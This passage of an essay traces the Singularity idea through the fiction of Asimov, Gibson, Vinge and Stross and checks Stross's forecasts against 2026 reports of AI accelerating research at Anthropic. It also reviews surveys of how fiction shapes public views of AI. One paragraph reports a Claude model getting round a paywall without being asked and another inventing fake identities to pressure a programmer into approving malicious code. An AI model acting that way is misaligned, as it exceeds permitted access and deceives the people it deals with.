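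The phrase "goals nobody chose" is also a little unfair to the people involved. Legislators wrote company law and can rewrite it, and owners can accept less profit or close the business. An engineer who discovers that an AI has learned the wrong goal may have no similar way to change or stop it.

The analogy is therefore useful for thinking about control, but it doesn't rule out AI being more disruptive than companies have been. AI might give a company a kind of speed that it can't get by hiring more people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, makes this point about Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argues that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done as one person, whereas AI may let each researcher fit ten working days into one. Such a company would need revenue as much as before, but it would no longer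 be slow.

### The forecast in late 2026

The best evidence about Stross's forecast comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen members of staff, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

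The measure is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. On the simplest reading, if progress rose from 10 points a year to 20, AI would be responsible for 8 of the extra 10.

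Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. The result depends a good deal on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

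Cotra explains that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. Suppose compute normally adds 4 points a year and methods add 6. To double the total to 20 while compute still adds 4, methods must add 16, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra's own range is two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model gives their work and this compute equal weight, so with the same compute, doubling the output takes four times the work and tripling it takes nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve. The two figures are strikingly close, but the model is very rough and people are not good judges of their own productivity.

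In October, however, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. The News International reported that AI writes more than three quarters of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

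AI could write most of a project's code without speeding up the project by much. If coding takes 30 per cent of the project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 70 per cent remains, and the project goes only 1.4 times as fast. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to remove nine tenths of the total time, including the time people spend waiting for experiments.

On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more excited. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), but he did not claim that the process runs by itself. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from 13 October. His remarks don't strictly contradict the October report, which covered an earlier period and the whole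 research process. But the safety report is better evidence because it states a finding, whereas Kavukcuoglu was describing his own products.

Stross was right that no hard takeoff was near, but the rest of his forecast now looks very doubtful. He ruled out any exponential burst driven by AI, and AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress at one leading laboratory. Whether this becomes a slow takeoff depends on whether each gain speeds up the next enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. However, Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks that readers would need to judge this finding.

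Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra puts this at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's separate early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra judges from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it.

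Stross's premise about what customers want has held up best. In 2011 he said people wanted computers that understand ordinary language and take hints, without needing every instruction spelled out. That is a fair description of what AI companies now sell, and their products don't need sleep as people do. His claims about uploading remain untested because nobody has uploaded a person, and the simulation argument still can't be tested.

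Stross assumed that building superhuman AI requires first building a machine equal to a human, and that premise failed. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But AI is speeding up the research, because researchers can hand over the parts it does well. The ethical "show-stoppers" that Stross foresaw also did not stop companies from building AI.

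His reassurance that a serving hand would be dangerous only to people with "self-destructive impulses" also looks weaker now. Bot Mutiny includes Anthropic's account of an internal statistics project in which its model Claude got round a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, though nobody had asked it to. In a British government test, another Claude model invented fake identities to pressure a real programmer to approve malicious code. An AI that is too intent on finishing its task could do either without having a will of its own.

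## How the idea passed between fiction, research and futurism

Some readers wrongly took *Accelerando* as a statement of Stross's belief in the Singularity, but the novel may still have changed what they expected of the future. People have made larger claims for science fiction's influence, such as that Asimov launched robotics or that Gibson inspired virtual reality. Often the only evidence for such claims is that a story resembles something that came later.

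In a strict sense, a story influenced a person only if that person would otherwise have believed or done something different. Nobody can rerun history to check, so the best we can do is grade the evidence:

- Testimony: the person says that the story changed what they thought or did.
- Citation: the person names the story or its author in their own work, or uses the author's term. This proves that they knew of it, but not that it changed anything.
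- Resemblance: the story is like the later idea. Alone, this is weak evidence, because both may come from an older source.

Testimony can mislead too, because people are fond of what they read as children and generous about authors who have just died. It also rarely comes with a comparison group. If a survey found that 60 per cent of roboticists had read Asimov as teenagers, we would still need to know whether the figure was lower in other professions.

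Fiction can influence someone's choice of career without influencing their ideas about the Singularity. A story could lead somebody to build robots but leave them with no opinion on whether machines will surpass people. Testimony of that kind is evidence that fiction influenced engineering. It is relevant to the Singularity only if it concerns accelerating change, the intelligence explosion or the prediction barrier.

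### Asimov's readers in the laboratory

The best evidence of Asimov's influence on robotics comes from Joseph Engelberger, whose company, Unimation, made the first industrial robot. At 84 he told Westfair Online, a business news site, that Asimov had speculated that such a thing was possible, and that he had thought, "Why don't I go ahead and build it?" He said he had read everything Asimov wrote and that it affected his work. He had credited Asimov decades earlier, so the claim doesn't rest only on what he remembered at 84. In the preface to his book *Robotics in Practice*, quoted in a company blog post, Robotiq's *Joseph F. Engelberger*, he says he is indebted to Asimov, who had "conveniently" taken up robots as a subject when he was a very young writer.

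Asimov's contribution to the robot is less clear. The mechanism came from the inventor George Devol, who had applied for a patent before he met Engelberger. Engelberger also credited General Motors, which told him it would try the robot if he built it. The Unimate started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it repeated stored movements beside a die-casting machine. Asimov seems to have given Engelberger the ambition to build robots, which may have been the scarcest thing the project needed, but the Unimate was not a step towards a superhuman machine. Even the robot Engelberger wanted at 84 was meant to find its way around his house and chat on any subject once somebody had downloaded the knowledge into it.

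Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a more important witness because he worked on intelligence itself. In an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature*, he recalled that by about 1940, when he was around thirteen, he had read all the classics by H. G. Wells and Aldous Huxley, and that Asimov and Robert Heinlein then renewed his interest. He later got to know Asimov and Heinlein, and he counted science-fiction writers, including Vinge, as his community. He had little interest in other novels, which he thought were all about "not very interesting people who make some mistake". He credits Asimov and several other writers with keeping up his interest in new ideas, but he doesn't mention any particular idea that he took from Asimov.

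Minsky (1992) was more specific in a note to some chapters cut from *The Turing Option*, the novel he wrote with Harry Harrison. He hoped to turn the leftover material into a book, and thought the only right title would be Asimov's term "Robopsychology". The drafts dealt with how to keep a robot, or a person, from going insane, a problem he said Asimov had explored. He had wanted to show them to Asimov, who was too ill. The robot Speedy, staggering around the selenium pool in Asimov's "Runaround", has roughly this problem. The problem concerns whether an intelligent machine would be stable enough to trust, but not whether it could design a better one.

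Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a profile based on a 1993 visit, reports that Minsky remembered Asimov declining to see the robots at MIT for fear that his imagination "would be weighed down by this boring realism".

Michael Schrage named two more of Asimov's readers in *Isaac Asimov*, a Los Angeles Times column published the week after Asimov died. He wrote that the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis had grown up avidly reading Asimov's fiction, and that "The Last Question" had tantalised J. Doyne Farmer, a pioneer of artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in computers and other artificial systems), since childhood. Schrage doesn't quote either man, so both accounts are second-hand.

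Farmer could be the link to Asimov, since "The Last Question" is the Asimov story that contains Good's loop, in which machines design their successors. But Schrage describes it as a story with a novel hypothesis about how life in the universe begins, which refers to the ending, where the last computer says "LET THERE BE LIGHT!" A child could love the story for that ending and hardly notice that the computers design their successors.

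Schrage also suggests that Asimov affected American science and engineering about as much as Paul Samuelson's textbook affected economists. But Asimov's stories couldn't teach anyone how to build a positronic brain, whereas economists learned methods from Samuelson that they went on to use.

### "Cyberspace" and the engineers

Gibson's clearest contribution to computing is the word "cyberspace". In *True Risks?*, the historian Abbate credits *Neuromancer* with supplying the word and with making life online look glamorous instead of nerdy. But most of the engineers she quotes credit Vinge's novella *True Names*, published three years before *Neuromancer*, for their ideas.

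In *True Names*, expert hackers connect their brains to a worldwide network and meet there as witches and warlocks, among castles and swamps that represent real computer systems. They have to hide their legal names from the government. Two of them fight the Mailman, who turns out to be a runaway AI from a military project. Vinge got the idea from an anonymous chat with a stranger on a shared computer. Neither could work out who the other was, so Vinge signed off by claiming to be a personality simulator, and then realised he had just lived a science-fiction story.

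Lucasfilm Games created Habitat, an early online world, in 1985. In an article about what they had learned, its designers used Gibson's word, writing that the people in "a cyberspace" define it more than the technology does. They named Vinge's novella *True Names* as their particular inspiration, and they had put his face on the game's money. Mark Pesce, who helped to create VRML, a standard for three-dimensional graphics online, said he was one of the people who had "dedicated their professional careers to realize Vinge's vision". The computer scientists Kirstie Bellman and Christopher Landauer cited the novella beside technical papers when they argued that virtual worlds would need more versatile software agents.

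The evidence for Gibson's influence is weaker. In 1992 Hillis argued that parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once, would make rich virtual worlds possible, and he recommended Gibson's work and *True Names* for a sense of what such worlds might be like. He doesn't say that either writer inspired him, and Abbate dates his parallel computer, the Connection Machine, to 1983, the year before *Neuromancer* came out. Abbate also quotes the geographer Jeremy Crampton, who traces the metaphor behind services such as Google Earth to the cyberspace of Vinge and Gibson, but Crampton was noting a resemblance and did not help build Google Earth.

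People who worked on games, chat programs and computer graphics could use "cyberspace" to describe a single place that they were all building. But using the word did not commit them to any view about superhuman machines, since someone can spend a career on virtual worlds and still expect people always to run them.

Most admirers of Vernor Vinge's *True Names* did not take the Singularity from it, although Vinge was about to give the idea a name. *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010) reports that many veterans of the early internet said the novella had influenced their views on policy, including questions about privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. Tim May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, read it in 1986. It helped prompt "The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto", which he distributed online in 1988 and which borrows Vinge's phrase "True Name". May later belonged to the Cypherpunks, a mailing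 list for people who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. New members were encouraged to read the novella, and the list's name came from cyberpunk, Gibson's genre.

Minsky gave a speech about *True Names* at a science-fiction awards banquet and then wrote an afterword for the 1983 edition. In the afterword, he predicted that people would soon stop writing programs and instead state what they wanted, leaving "intention-understanding programs" to produce the code. He thought the ultimate risk would come when people designed programs to pursue goals and to make themselves more and more powerful, as the runaway AI in the story, the Mailman, does.

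A story about cyberspace, by Vinge rather than Gibson, led Minsky, one of the founders of AI, to describe something close to Good's loop. But he may not have learned the idea from the story. Good had published the argument eighteen years earlier, and much of the afterword is about how well Vinge's network fits Minsky's own theory of the mind, which he was about to publish. On that subject, at least, the story illustrated what he already thought.

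### From a mailing list into a novel, and perhaps into Kurzweil

With Stross, most of the influence went the other way, from futurists into fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* judges that Vinge's Singularity has shaped his career more than anything else, starting with "Lobsters". In the 2025 interview with the news agency AFP carried by Black Belt News Network, Stross said he had been an overworked programmer at an exponentially growing internet start-up, close to a nervous breakdown and "trying to bottle up all the future shock I was living with". He remembered the members of the Extropians' list as "interesting and very odd people", whose enthusiasms included cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them.

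Some of these borrowings are visible in *Accelerando* itself. The Matrioshka brain is Robert Bradbury's design. The researchers upload the lobsters by replacing one neuron at a time with a simulation, much as Moravec had imagined doing with people in *Mind Children* (1988).

Stross's recollections are more reliable about his sources than about dates. At a public discussion that The Space Review reported, he said that the Singularity began with Vinge in the early 1990s. Vinge's piece in *Omni* had appeared in 1983, but Stross joined the Extropians' discussions in the early 1990s, so he may have been remembering when the idea reached him. He also complained that the concept "got contaminated with a bunch of other stuff" from Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. By that standard, *Accelerando* is contaminated too, since Moravec's idea of uploading first attracted Stross to the subject.

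Stross told AFP that he believes Kurzweil "strip-mined" the Extropians' conversations for his books predicting the Singularity. His opinion carries some weight because he knew what people had said on the Extropians' mailing list, but he is inferring from resemblance and doesn't know what Kurzweil read. Kurzweil could have found many of the same ideas in Vinge's and Moravec's published work.

Kurzweil and Stross probably did not get the basic picture from each other. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which forecasts machines more intelligent than people, came out in 1999, two years before any part of *Accelerando*. But Stross says he wrote "Lobsters", the first story in *Accelerando*, in 1998, before Kurzweil's book was published. He could have used the book for the later stories, and Kurzweil could have read some of those before he published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

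A speaker in Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story* discovered the Singularity around 2006 when he happened to read *Accelerando* and *The Singularity Is Near* close together, and calls them "basically the same exact book". One may have borrowed from the other, but both may instead have drawn on Vinge, Moravec and possibly a mailing list where one person's idea could reach everyone within a day. The faster ideas spread, the harder it is to tell who had them first. Vinge had noticed in 1993 that they were spreading faster. When he began writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, but by then the delay seemed to be about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be running out of imagination.

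Stross's fiction brought some people to the Singularity. The host of Singularity Weblog, a blog and podcast about the subject, says the decision to start it was partly due to Stross's work. Unlike Engelberger's testimony, this concerns the Singularity. The *Philosophy Portal* speaker is a less certain case, because the speaker has forgotten which of the two books came first. The idea was already more than twenty years old when it reached them, so Stross helped to spread it but was not alone in shaping it for them.

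Stross still takes material from futurists. He told AFP that one of his current projects is about humanity's distant descendants, who fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an "AI upload heaven" that nobody has built. Their religions come from what the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres call TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of beliefs that includes transhumanism and Extropianism.

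### The sources of Vinge's essay

Vinge's 1993 essay provides a test of all these claims. A science-fiction novelist wrote it, it did more than any other text to make the Singularity famous, and he listed and annotated his sources. If Asimov or Gibson had shaped the idea, their work ought to appear there. (Stross had yet to write about it.) These are the nine works of fiction on the list:

| Work | What Vinge uses it for |
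|---|---|
| Olaf Stapledon, *Star Maker* | Writers could once place posthuman beings millions of years in the future |
| Poul Anderson, "Kings Who Die" (1962) | Direct links between brains and computers |
| Frank Herbert, *Dune* | Laws against building thinking machines |
| Vernor Vinge, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) | Links between brains and computers, and early awareness of the danger |
| Hannes Alfvén, *The End of Man?* (1966) | Early awareness of the danger |
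| Larry Niven, "The Ethics of Madness" (1967) | An immortal mind that never grows |
| Vernor Vinge, "True Names" (1981) | A human-level AI that runs very slowly on weak hardware |
| Greg Bear, "Blood Music" (1983) | Enormous change within hours |
| Michael Swanwick, *Vacuum Flowers* (1986–87) | An awakened internet as a nightmare |

Asimov's name is in the reference list of Vinge's essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" only because *Vacuum Flowers* first ran in *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*. In the text, Vinge mentions him while answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology. Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely if they confined them physically or built rules into them. Vinge puts "Asimov's Laws" in brackets after the rules without giving a reference, which shows that he could count on his readers to know the Laws. But he was objecting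 to Drexler's proposal, and he could have made the same objection if Asimov had never written anything.

Gibson's absence is more telling, because *Neuromancer* seems relevant to two passages. Vinge cites Swanwick for the danger of a network that wakes up. He cites Anderson's stories and his own for links between brains and computers, and those stories were published almost twenty years before Gibson's novel.

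A list of sources is still an imperfect record of what influenced a writer. Vinge discusses Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find its source, and he used the entry in his reference list to ask readers for help. If he could lose the source of an idea he knew was Good's, he could also have forgotten that a story had influenced him.

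Vinge cites fiction mostly for illustration. His dates depend on the growth of computing power, for which he cites Moravec's *Mind Children*. He adds that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Thinking Machines, the company for which Hillis designed his supercomputers, hosted the workshop. Hillis had read Asimov's books as a boy, which links them indirectly to Vinge's dates. By the strict definition this link is not influence, because the participants would presumably have given the same estimate if Hillis had never read them.

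Vinge's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any of the nine stories. His argument for a prediction barrier relies more on science fiction, because part of his evidence is that novelists had been unable to extrapolate beyond a certain point. Vinge had met this limit himself when Campbell rejected his story about a superhuman, telling him that nobody could write it. Through that rejection, Campbell, who was also Asimov's editor, has the best claim of anyone in Asimov's circle to have affected the idea of the Singularity.

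### Would the idea have arisen anyway?

Good knew that science fiction had made the point before him, since he remarked on how seldom anyone made it elsewhere, though he named no story in that remark. He did not need science fiction to suggest the subject to him, because he had worked with Turing, who was predicting by 1951 that machines would outstrip people. A few years after making the remark, Good contributed to fiction himself as an adviser on Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

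Even less evidence connects von Neumann with fiction. His 1949 lectures were part of his mathematical work on machines that reproduce themselves. He may have read science fiction, as many physicists and mathematicians did, but that would show only that he could have borrowed from it.

Vinge's piece in *Omni* appeared about a year and a half before *Neuromancer* and eighteen years before "Lobsters", so he could not have taken the idea from either. Gibson had published some short stories by then, but there is no sign that Vinge took the idea from them.

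Asimov wrote early enough to influence the idea, but others came before him. Campbell published "The Last Evolution" in 1932, when Asimov was twelve, and Stapledon was writing about posthuman minds in the same decade. Minsky (2011), in *Olaf Stapledon's science fiction*, thought Stapledon was perhaps one of the first to imagine people evolving into something superintelligent and going through "inexplicable transformations". That is close to the prediction barrier. By the time Asimov's "The Last Question" came out in 1956, von Neumann and Turing had each described part of the idea. Since so many people arrived at it separately, it probably didn't depend on any one of them.

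Brown (2012), in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*, similarly thinks that the debate about how robots should behave would have happened without Asimov, but that the Three Laws have certainly shaped it. Discussion of the Singularity would also have happened without Asimov. The Laws have mainly shaped the question of whether rules could keep a superhuman machine under control, because that is where Vinge and others brought them up.

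The table gives the grade of the best evidence for each claim. A high grade means the influence is well documented, even if it had little to do with the Singularity.

| Writer | Claimed influence | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | Engelberger's decision to build industrial robots | His own words, in an interview and a preface | Testimony |
| Asimov | Minsky's interest in how artificial minds stay sane | His recollections, and his use of "robopsychology" | Testimony for the interest, citation for the subject |
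| Asimov | The imaginations of Hillis and J. Doyne Farmer | A newspaper column that quotes neither | Second-hand testimony |
| Asimov | Vinge's argument about controlling superhuman machines | Vinge names the Laws and rejects them | Citation |
| Asimov | Good's intelligence explosion | Both describe machines that design better machines | Resemblance |
| Gibson | The language of virtual-reality designers | They use the word "cyberspace" | Citation |
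| Gibson | Hillis's work on parallel computers | He recommended Gibson nine years after inventing his machine | Citation |
| Gibson | Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up | *Neuromancer* has one, but Vinge cites Swanwick | Resemblance |
| Stross | Kurzweil's forecasts | Similar books, with older sources available to both men | Resemblance |
| Stross | The launch of a Singularity podcast | The host's own words | Testimony |
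| Stross, as the person influenced | Ideas from Vinge, Moravec and the Extropians | His own words, and borrowed designs in *Accelerando* | Testimony |

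## What fiction does to public expectations

Joseph Engelberger credited Isaac Asimov with making him want to build robots. Most people can't say where their picture of AI came from, so psychologists and political scientists have tried to find out with surveys and experiments. A story can give its audience an image, change their attitude, or change their estimate of how likely something is. A film about sharks might leave viewers picturing a fin moving towards a swimmer, wanting the authorities to kill sharks, or thinking an attack is likely this summer. These effects can occur separately. Many people who shudder at the fin know that attacks are very rare and swim anyway.

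The Singularity is a claim about what will happen and roughly when, so fiction's effect on the public's estimates matters most here. Researchers also know least about this effect.

### Images from films people haven't seen

How often people mention fiction when they talk about AI depends heavily on the question. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) asked 1,078 people in Britain how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI, and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half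 after, and asked each to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted.

Hungarian students don't necessarily think about films more than the British do. People explaining AI to a friend are likely to give a definition, while people asked to imagine the worst possible future are more likely to tell a story.

Asimov appears in these answers mainly as the source of a Hollywood film. Every work the British respondents named was a film or television series. In the American survey, 35 people mentioned *The Terminator* or its villain, the military computer Skynet, and 15 mentioned *I, Robot* or Will Smith, who starred in the 2004 film. Neither Gibson nor Stross was among the names mentioned most often in either country.

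People can also pick up an image second-hand. Only 15 of the Budapest students liked science fiction, and others knew its plots from friends and internet jokes. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one of them said. Similarly, someone who has never heard of Gibson may picture computer data as a glowing city, and a survey that counts titles would miss his influence.

The students found it much easier to imagine bad futures than good ones. They described civil war against robots or a machine dictatorship, and about a third simply named a film and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. Their good futures had better hospitals and robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and worry that people cannot argue for a future they cannot picture. Stories such as "The Last Question", in which superhuman machines serve people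 faithfully for trillions of years, might help close this gap, but students who have only seen the famous films will not have come across them.

### Attitudes to robots, weapons and AI

Small experiments suggest that reading a story about a robot can make people more welcoming towards it. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) introduced 75 people to Telenoid, a pale humanlike robot with stumps for arms. Before meeting it, some read a short story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did, according to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction.

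In a later experiment, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, a film about an ageing jewel thief and his helpful robot, and 27 others a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The robot film gave students a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot is. Students with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later. Because the experiment randomly assigned only the films, it supports a causal claim only about the film's effect on students' idea of a robot, and the other two links are correlations.

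With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only large effects, equivalent to a difference of at least five or six centimetres in average height between two groups of adults of the same sex.

Larger American studies found weaker effects. In a 2018 study described on Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 people about weapons that choose their own targets. Calling these weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to how many people opposed them. Across the whole sample, first asking people which science-fiction films they had seen made no significant difference either. Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, not the label.

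Heavy viewers of science fiction were the exception. They opposed the weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if the questions about films came first. This extra opposition is the better evidence of an effect, because Young and Carpenter controlled who was asked about films first but not who had spent years watching films about robots.

Because people choose which films they see, films can appear to change minds even when they don't. Suppose 20 people in 100 worry about AI, and half of them go to see a robot film that changes no one's opinion, compared with a quarter of the other 80. Then 10 of the 30 viewers worry about AI (33 per cent), compared with 10 of the 70 people who stayed at home (14 per cent).

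Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, avoided this problem by assigning pictures at random. They used the same 1,936 Americans as Brewer and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not independent. Each person read a sentence praising AI, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. Some saw pictures of Skynet and Ultron, another murderous film AI, while others saw household assistants, friendly robots or no picture.

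On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who read only the praise averaged 2.59, and people who read only the warning averaged 2.41. In the comparison with height, that gap is about one centimetre. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves but mattered more when combined with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who got the warning with the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who got the praise with Alexa and Siri.

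Six months later, Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same people again. How much science fiction they watched did not by itself predict any change in their support. But among people who followed technology news closely, regular viewers of science fiction scored 2.89 for support and non-viewers 2.30, after allowing for their earlier views. Among those who never followed such news, the two groups scored almost the same. News coverage at the time mostly presented AI as progress. Support was lower among people who both watched a lot of science fiction and talked a lot about technology.

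On this evidence, fiction mostly strengthens a message that people are already getting elsewhere. It may also affect attitudes that AI researchers haven't asked about. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), a study of dystopian stories in general, reported three experiments in which such stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. It found no sign that the stories reduced trust in politics, although many people had assumed they would.

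### Estimates of what will happen, and when

Before ChatGPT existed, the British survey measured how many people expected something like a superhuman machine. Cave and colleagues gave respondents eight claims about what AI might do. The table shows percentages for five of them and leaves out people who gave middling scores.

| AI might … | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
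|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 | 5 |
| make people over-reliant on machines and replace them | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 | 12 |
| let computers become more powerful than us | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 | 16 |
| let people live forever | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 | 28 |
| make people more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 | 30 |

About one person in five expected to feel the effects, in their lifetime, of computers becoming more powerful than people. This is fairly high for an idea so closely associated with films, but the claim doesn't cover machines that improve themselves or how fast the change would come. The survey also can't show where the expectation came from. British tabloids often illustrate news about AI with the Terminator, and Cave and colleagues expected them to reach people with lower incomes and less education. Yet these people were less likely than others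 to have heard the claim (39 per cent against 47).

The Budapest interviews are more useful here because they separated what people could imagine from what they expected. Only six of the 60 students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. So films had given them a vivid picture of machines taking over without convincing them that it would happen soon. Vinge's predicted date for the Singularity was more than a century earlier than theirs for the worst outcomes. By 2024 and 2025, students relied less on films and more on their own use of ChatGPT, which made the films seem more plausible to some and more exaggerated to others.

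For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to say that AI could take over the world. But those who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to say it could, by the researchers' measure.

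That finding is weaker than it sounds. It rests on 108 of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic and 33 of the 175 who did not, or 24 per cent against 19. A gap of that size between two such groups could easily be chance. The researchers report it as statistically significant, probably because their test also included people who had no opinion on realism. The link with optimism is much stronger. Among people who took a side, 83 per cent of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about AI's future, against 64 per cent of those who didn't. Fear of film robots is unlikely to explain that result.

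None of these experiments asked people when they expected machines to surpass humans. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, notes that there is little research on how people revise their beliefs about AI risk after hearing arguments. There is even less on the effect of reading novels. A proper test would give some people *Accelerando* and others a family saga without computers, then ask both groups when, if ever, machines will surpass humans. It would need several hundred volunteers willing to read a whole novel.

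### Film villains and familiar robots

Some people who take the Singularity seriously think films have harmed the idea. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, argues that blockbusters have tied the word to armies of hostile robots, and that critics often attack the plots of films instead of the published arguments. Nearly all of those arguments are about machines that are indifferent to people, such as one that would use the Earth's material for something else without any hostility towards those who live there.

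Films also tend to leave out Good's loop. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* observes that science-fiction writers have a habit of "leaving the room" when a machine becomes intelligent. In *The Terminator*, Skynet simply "got smart". In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer exchange messages the audience never sees and within minutes merge into a single all-knowing mind.

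The same essay is a good example of Eden's complaint. It suggests that people in power may ignore the Singularity because they recognise it as science fiction, and concludes that the idea is a faith built on stories. It traces the idea from von Neumann to Vinge without mentioning Good, whose argument does not depend on fiction. It also makes a fair point, unrelated to films, that leading AI researchers had repeatedly forecast human-level machines within a few years and been wrong.

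Eden's complaint that villains have replaced the arguments holds only if people would otherwise have been likely to hear those arguments. Without *The Terminator*, most cinema-goers would probably be discussing another film rather than Good's 1965 paper. The complaint is more convincing about journalists and critics, who could have read the arguments but responded to the films instead.

In *The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity*, the novelist Hertling (2014) argues the opposite, that "familiarity reduces hysteria". He thinks people have stayed fairly calm about AI because they grew up with stories about likeable machines, such as Asimov's robots and the androids of *Star Wars*, as well as murderous ones. No such stories prepared the public for genetically modified food, which met with far more alarm.

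Mara and Appel's experiment partly supports him, but feeling at ease with one odd-looking robot is very different from feeling that way about machines that surpass everybody. The British public was not especially calm about AI. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe it, 36 gave only a short expression of anxiety, such as "scary" or "creepy".

Calm is good only if there is little to fear. Vicsek and Pinter found that gloomy films had made a few students more positive about AI, because the students reacted against the exaggeration. The researchers point out that people may dismiss a real danger precisely because it resembles a film.

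### Where people meet the three writers now

The best-known film to use one of Asimov's titles, *I, Robot*, ends in the kind of robot uprising he had set out to avoid. Its central computer decides that the Three Laws oblige it to protect humanity from itself, and sends robots to confine people to their homes. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" reason in a similar way but take control far more quietly. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 51 per cent of respondents called the film's portrayal of AI realistic, compared with 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films and 29 per cent for *The Matrix*.

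Apple's television series *Foundation*, which began in 2021, is a subtler adaptation of Asimov. One of its main characters is Demerzel, an ancient robot who serves a dynasty of emperors and largely controls them. In the books, Demerzel is an alias of Daneel, the robot who formulated the Zeroth Law.

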